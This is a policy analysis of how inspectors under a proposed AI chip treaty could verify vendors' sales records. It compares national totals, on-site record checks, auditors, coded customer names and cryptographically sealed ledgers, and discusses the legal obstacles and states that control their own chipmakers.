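A voluntary programme leaves companies with several legal risks. A seller may breach a confidentiality agreement it signed before giving a quotation, or break European data-protection law by passing on the enquirer's name. An innocent enquirer might sue for defamation. The seller may also worry that investigators will ask about its own past sales.

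Publicity is another risk. The IAEA published the names of companies whose equipment it had found in Iraq, even though export controls had not covered that equipment. A second former official recalls that representatives of the companies and their governments came to Vienna "very upset", but thinks publication helped persuade states to cooperate. The later programme instead promised participating governments a high degree of confidentiality.

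Banks face similar risks when they suspect a customer of money laundering. Many countries address those risks by requiring banks to report their suspicions and protecting them from lawsuits over reports made in good faith. Chip vendors have no such general duty, so a distributor that turns away a suspicious buyer need not tell anyone, and the buyer can try another.

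## What arrangements would give inspectors what they need?

Chip inspectors couldn't simply copy either treaty's system, because chemical declarations leave out almost every customer and nuclear export reports leave out domestic sales. They could instead combine parts of both with methods from accounting and cryptography. Inspectors could receive totals through a national authority, read itemised records on site, rely on an independent auditor, match coded customer names across vendors, or have vendors seal their records in advance and open a sample later.

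### A gap of 60,000 chips

To compare these arrangements, suppose vendors report selling 400,000 AI chips into a state, counting each chip once, but the state declares only 340,000. The table shows where the chips went, which inspectors do not know at first.

| Buyer | Vendors' records | State's declaration | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud company | 320,000 | 300,000 | 20,000 |
| AI developer | 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
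| 25 small trading companies | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Total | 400,000 | 340,000 | 60,000 |

If inspectors have only the bottom row, they know that 15% of the chips are missing from the declaration, but not who bought them. When they ask the state to explain, it produces papers showing that the cloud company resold 8,000 chips abroad and had 12,000 still in crates when officials compiled the declaration. The state says the other 40,000 must have failed. Totals for each model and quarter would help inspectors test that claim. If most of the missing chips were a new model that arrived in the past six months, mass failure would be an unlikely explanation.

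Inspectors would learn much more from itemised records. They would see that 25 trading companies had each bought 1,600 chips through several distributors and had all given the same warehouse as their delivery address, which inspectors could then visit.

Publishing totals can also reveal roughly how many chips a customer bought. The cloud company bought 80% of the 400,000 chips. If the inspectorate published that total, the AI developer could subtract its own 40,000 and conclude that the cloud company bought at most 360,000, which is 12.5% too high. This error equals the remaining customers' purchases divided by the cloud company's (40,000 ÷ 320,000), so it shrinks as the largest buyer's share grows. The developer could then use the next total to estimate how fast its rival was expanding.

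Statistical offices often withhold a figure when one company accounts for most of it. The inspectorate could likewise keep the total confidential, but its own staff would still see it. Reporting figures in broad ranges, as chemical declarations do, could also hide the 60,000 missing chips.

### Totals from a national authority

Under the simplest arrangement, each vendor tells its home state every quarter how many chips of each model it delivered to each country. The national authority removes double counting and sends the totals to the inspectorate. The inspectorate adds up the totals from all the home states and compares them with the importing state's declaration.

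*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which predates the current proposals, considers a hypothetical agreement under which states would report the existence, locations and unique identifiers of their most advanced AI chips to an international body. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, each state would register its chip clusters within 120 days, with locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors could then compare the register with vendors' totals.

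States could start sending totals sooner than they could set up any of the other arrangements, because BIS already collects much of the necessary export data.

Inspectors would depend heavily on how well each authority checked its companies' figures. If an authority passed the figures on unchecked, inspectors would in effect be relying on the companies' word. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) discusses a Commerce Department audit which found that regulators were not consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up.

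### Records that inspectors read on site

Inspectors could instead visit the vendor. They would receive a numbered list of deliveries without customers' names and choose some at random. The vendor's staff would show them the order, invoice and shipping papers for each, and inspectors would note whether the documents matched. They would leave without copies, much as nuclear inspectors do with especially sensitive designs.

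Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors could spot-check limited samples of sales data rather than review complete records. A small sample can be enough when the problem is widespread. In the example, 10% of the chips went to the trading companies. If inspectors picked 29 chips at random, the chance that none of them went to those companies would be 0.9 to the power of 29, or just under 5%. If only 1% of entries were false, inspectors would need to check 299 to have about the same chance of finding one.

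This method would not reveal a sale that the vendor had left out of its ledger. Inspectors should therefore also record the serial numbers of chips in a data centre and ask the vendor to find them in the ledger.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose a similar check for American export controls. An auditor, the exporter or BIS would trace a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the final facility, using contracts, shipping papers and the facility's receipts. Avellar and Grunewald consider the method relatively established and not invasive, but rate its effectiveness low because sellers can forge documents and foreign resellers are hard to follow. For now they would use it mainly to confirm that American companies and their subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers. Treaty inspectors could follow the chips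 further if the resellers' home states had agreed to open those companies' records.

### An auditor who certifies the totals

An auditor could read the chipmaker's whole sales ledger instead of the inspectors. The auditor would promise confidentiality, compare the sales with payments, production figures and shipping papers, and visit some of the buyers. It would then certify a total, perhaps with a margin of error. Inspectors would see the certificate and could repeat a few of the checks, but the customers' names would normally stay with the auditor.

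Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* contains the most detailed recent proposal for auditors in the chip trade. Importers of certain goods would have to hire a private auditor accredited by BIS. The auditor would look for diverted chips, mainly through random visits. BIS would approve the auditor's plan and could penalise the auditor for not carrying it out. Accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and new specialist companies could all apply for accreditation.

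BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and does about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all controlled goods. Grunewald estimates that auditors would need about 70 inspections a month per million AI chips to have a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. That would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' price. If costs rise in proportion to the number of chips, auditing the 400,000 chips in the example would take 28 inspections a month and cost $1 million a year.

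According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS had no system for accrediting such auditors as of mid-2026. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that a team of three could start one in two to five months, and that 6 to 14 people could then run it. These auditors would check where chips are, so certifying vendors' sales would be extra work.

An auditor might be lenient with the company that pays it. *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) compared four ways a global clothing brand obtained auditors to check its suppliers' working conditions. The brand's in-house auditors produced better audits and recorded more violations. The inspectorate would be in the brand's position, since it would also want to know what other organisations were doing. Clothing factories are very different from chip sales, but the result suggests that the inspectorate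 should employ the auditors itself, or at least choose and pay them.

Auditors also depend on the records they receive. *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that a buyer's certificate about how it will use controlled goods is only the buyer's own statement, and that a buyer planning to divert the goods will not admit it.

Even a site visit can mislead inspectors. In the Supermicro smuggling case of March 2026, American prosecutors allege that the defendants filled a facility with non-working replica servers with fake labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that inspectors check the credentials of staff and visitors, look for tampered labels and make sure the equipment runs.

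### Coded customer names

Vendors could hide customers' names but still let inspectors spot a buyer who uses several vendors. All vendors would use the same method to replace the customer's name, its owner's name and the delivery address with codes. An independent matching office would add up the purchases under each code. It would ask for a name only if the purchases exceeded an agreed limit or did not match the declaration.

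Vendors could make the codes with a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string and is practically impossible to reverse. But an outsider could run every company in a business register through the same function and see which codes matched. To prevent this, the calculation would need to include a secret key, which could be held by a separate organisation that issues the codes. That organisation would know the customers' names but not how many chips each bought, while the matching office would see only codes and quantities.

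In the example, the 25 trading companies would have 25 different codes, but their orders, for a total of 40,000 chips, would all share one address code. The matching office would notice that immediately. It would probably miss the connection if each company had used its own address and concealed its owner. The codes would also do little to protect the cloud company, since anyone familiar with the market could guess who had bought 320,000 chips.

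No public system does this for chip sales, but Avellar and Grunewald propose several parts of one. Auditors or screening companies would report on a vendor's customer checks, identifying each customer by an ID number, and BIS's software would compare these reports with licences and shipment records. BIS would also keep a central registry of who owns which chips. They suggest that cloud companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud, because a customer could split its computing among several providers.

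### Records sealed in advance

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that nobody can learn the contents from the commitment, and that the sender cannot later reveal different contents. If vendors sealed their ledgers this way before states made their declarations, they could not later adjust their sales figures to match what the states declared.

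Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed a scheme of this kind for North Korea's nuclear sites. A chip vendor could adapt it as follows:

1. It writes an entry for each chip, with the serial number, buyer, delivery address and date, and adds a random number so that nobody can guess the entry and test the guess.
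2. It hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one string is left.
3. It gives inspectors that final string, which can be as short as 256 bits.
4. Inspectors choose some serial numbers, and the vendor reveals those entries with the other hashes needed to recalculate the final string.
5. If the result matches, the vendor has not changed the entry since sealing the ledger. Inspectors then check whether the chip is where the entry places it.

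Each round of pairing halves the number of strings. For 400,000 chips the vendor needs 19 rounds, because 2^19 (524,288) is the first power of two above 400,000. To check one chip, inspectors need only its entry and 19 other hashes, and they learn nothing about the other 399,999 chips.

Inspectors could visit the delivery address or ask to see the chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest choosing chips at random by serial number and giving their owners 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy or commercial office. An international inspectorate could use its own regional offices instead. Data centres already replace faulty chips regularly, so removing a few more should not disrupt them much.

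The North Korean scheme also deals with omissions. Philippe and colleagues divide the country into a grid of 151,200 points and give each one a fixed place in the sealed record, even if there is nothing at that point. If American officials suspected a site, North Korea would have to unseal the matching part of the record and show whether it had declared anything. A chip vendor could give every serial number a fixed place in the same way. If inspectors found a chip in an undeclared building and the place for its serial number was empty, the vendor would have to explain why it had recorded no sale.

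Sealed record-keeping is more developed for warheads than for chips. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes an open-source system, which Perry developed with Daniil Zhukov, that links sealed records over each warhead's life. Their team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. The system uses zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that data obey a rule without revealing the data. A chip vendor could use one to prove that its sealed entries add up to the total it reported.

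The warhead system also combines American and Russian hash functions, so neither country has to rely entirely on the other's standard. The United States and China could do the same. Getting designers, server makers and distributors to keep their records in a common format would be harder.

### Which obstacles would remain?

The table assumes that the vendor's home state has joined the agreement but has not yet passed new laws to carry it out.

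| Obstacle | Totals | Read on site | Auditor | Coded names | Sealed records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of trade secrets | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Contract secrecy | Removes, unless one buyer dominates | Leaves | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Antitrust claims | Weakens | Removes | Weakens | Leaves | Removes |
| Limits on power over foreign vendors | Removes | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
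| Data-protection law | Removes | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Blocking laws | Removes | Weakens | Weakens | Leaves | Weakens |
| False records | Leaves | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |

Totals face the least legal difficulty because the home state collects them itself and they normally contain no names, but they are also the easiest figures to falsify. Reading records on site lets inspectors test the documents, but the vendor breaks a strict confidentiality clause as soon as it shows them a customer's name. Coded names raise the most antitrust problems because competitors have to take part in one system, and a blocking law may stop the codes from leaving the country.

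Inspectors would do better with a combination of arrangements. Vendors could send quarterly totals through their governments and seal the ledgers that support those totals. Inspectors would open a small random sample of the ledgers on the vendor's premises. If a gap remained after the state had explained what it could, they would ask for the names of buyers missing from the declaration. In the example, inspectors would learn the names of the 25 trading companies and a few sampled buyers, but would not need the cloud company's full order history.

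### What the agreement and national laws would need

Scher and colleagues cite American laws that carried out the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances as precedents for binding private companies. For chip vendors' records, the agreement and the laws behind it would need at least six provisions:

- A duty on each state to compel its own companies to report. It should cover designers, foundries, server makers and distributors, and include domestic deliveries and sales from previous years. The draft agreement gives inspectors access to records but leaves the methods for monitoring production and sales to a later annex.
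- A right to pass the data on. National law should name the inspectorate as a recipient and require officials to send the records.
- An override of contract secrecy. The draft cancels confidentiality terms that would silence whistleblowers, but has no equivalent for a vendor's routine reports. The law should also specify when a vendor may not warn a customer about a request.
- An antitrust defence for vendors that help to run a shared system, similar to the American one for oil companies' data.
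- Limits on use. Inspectors should use the records only to check compliance, and governments should not use them for tax cases or to help their own chipmakers win customers.
- Penalties for leaks, with a promise to lift the immunity of any inspector who sells or publishes a record, and compensation for the vendor.

The draft by Scher and colleagues contains a serious conflict over how records may be used. It requires the inspectorate to protect commercial secrets, but also to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. If inspectors took copies of Nvidia's customer records, Chinese officials would get them too, and American officials would get Huawei's. The two governments want this access to reach their own conclusions about compliance. To protect commercial secrets, they would have to accept less access to vendors' records or leave the most sensitive ones on the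 vendors' premises.

### When a state controls its vendors

All five arrangements work best when the vendor's books are independent of the state's declaration. A government that controls its chipmakers can falsify both. Suppose a state's own company makes 150,000 chips and secretly sends 50,000 to the army. The company records 100,000 and the state declares the same number. The invoices look genuine, and an auditor who sees only those books certifies them. Sealing the ledger would only commit the company to the false number in advance.

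Inspectors would face this problem with the two countries that matter most, since China has Huawei and SMIC and the United States has Nvidia. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a count may not give enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines it. Vendors' records are much better evidence about imported chips than about domestic ones, because the importing state would need help from a foreign company or smugglers to hide the chips.

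Perry offers a partial answer from the nuclear case. The United States and Russia each need an accurate database of their own warheads. If officials also kept a false one, they could lose track of a weapon, and foreign intelligence might notice that the false records contradicted what it saw. A chipmaker, too, needs accurate figures to order materials and pay suppliers. But losing a chip is far less dangerous than losing a warhead, so a government might be more willing to accept some confusion in its records.

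Inspectors could check the company's suppliers. If each chip needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, 150,000 chips need 900,000 stacks, while the false books account for only 600,000. A foreign memory maker's records would show the other 300,000. Under the draft agreement, inspectors would monitor memory production, chip fabrication, packaging and server assembly directly, which would make it harder to leave chips out of the books. This check is weaker if the state can make all the main parts itself, and Scher and colleagues note that China's domestic supply chain is growing.

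Other states could also look for the chips without the government's help. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, includes satellite images and intelligence operations among these unilateral methods. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 50,000 similar chips would need 35 megawatts, not counting cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. A state could hide those 50,000 chips by splitting them among 100 sites with 500 each, and Scher and Thiergart worry that it could still use them together.

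People who know about the hidden chips may be a better source. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could use these three with relatively little preparation, but the results would depend on how many people knew the secret and how loyal they were.

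Whistleblowers would need a reason to take the risk. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) proposes an American reward programme modelled on the SEC's. An engineer in an authoritarian state would need protection more than money. The draft agreement would require its members to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection.

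A credible tip could lead to a challenge inspection. Under the draft, the state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours and could face up to 20 such inspections a year. But the agreement's Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory, even if it had falsified both sets of records.
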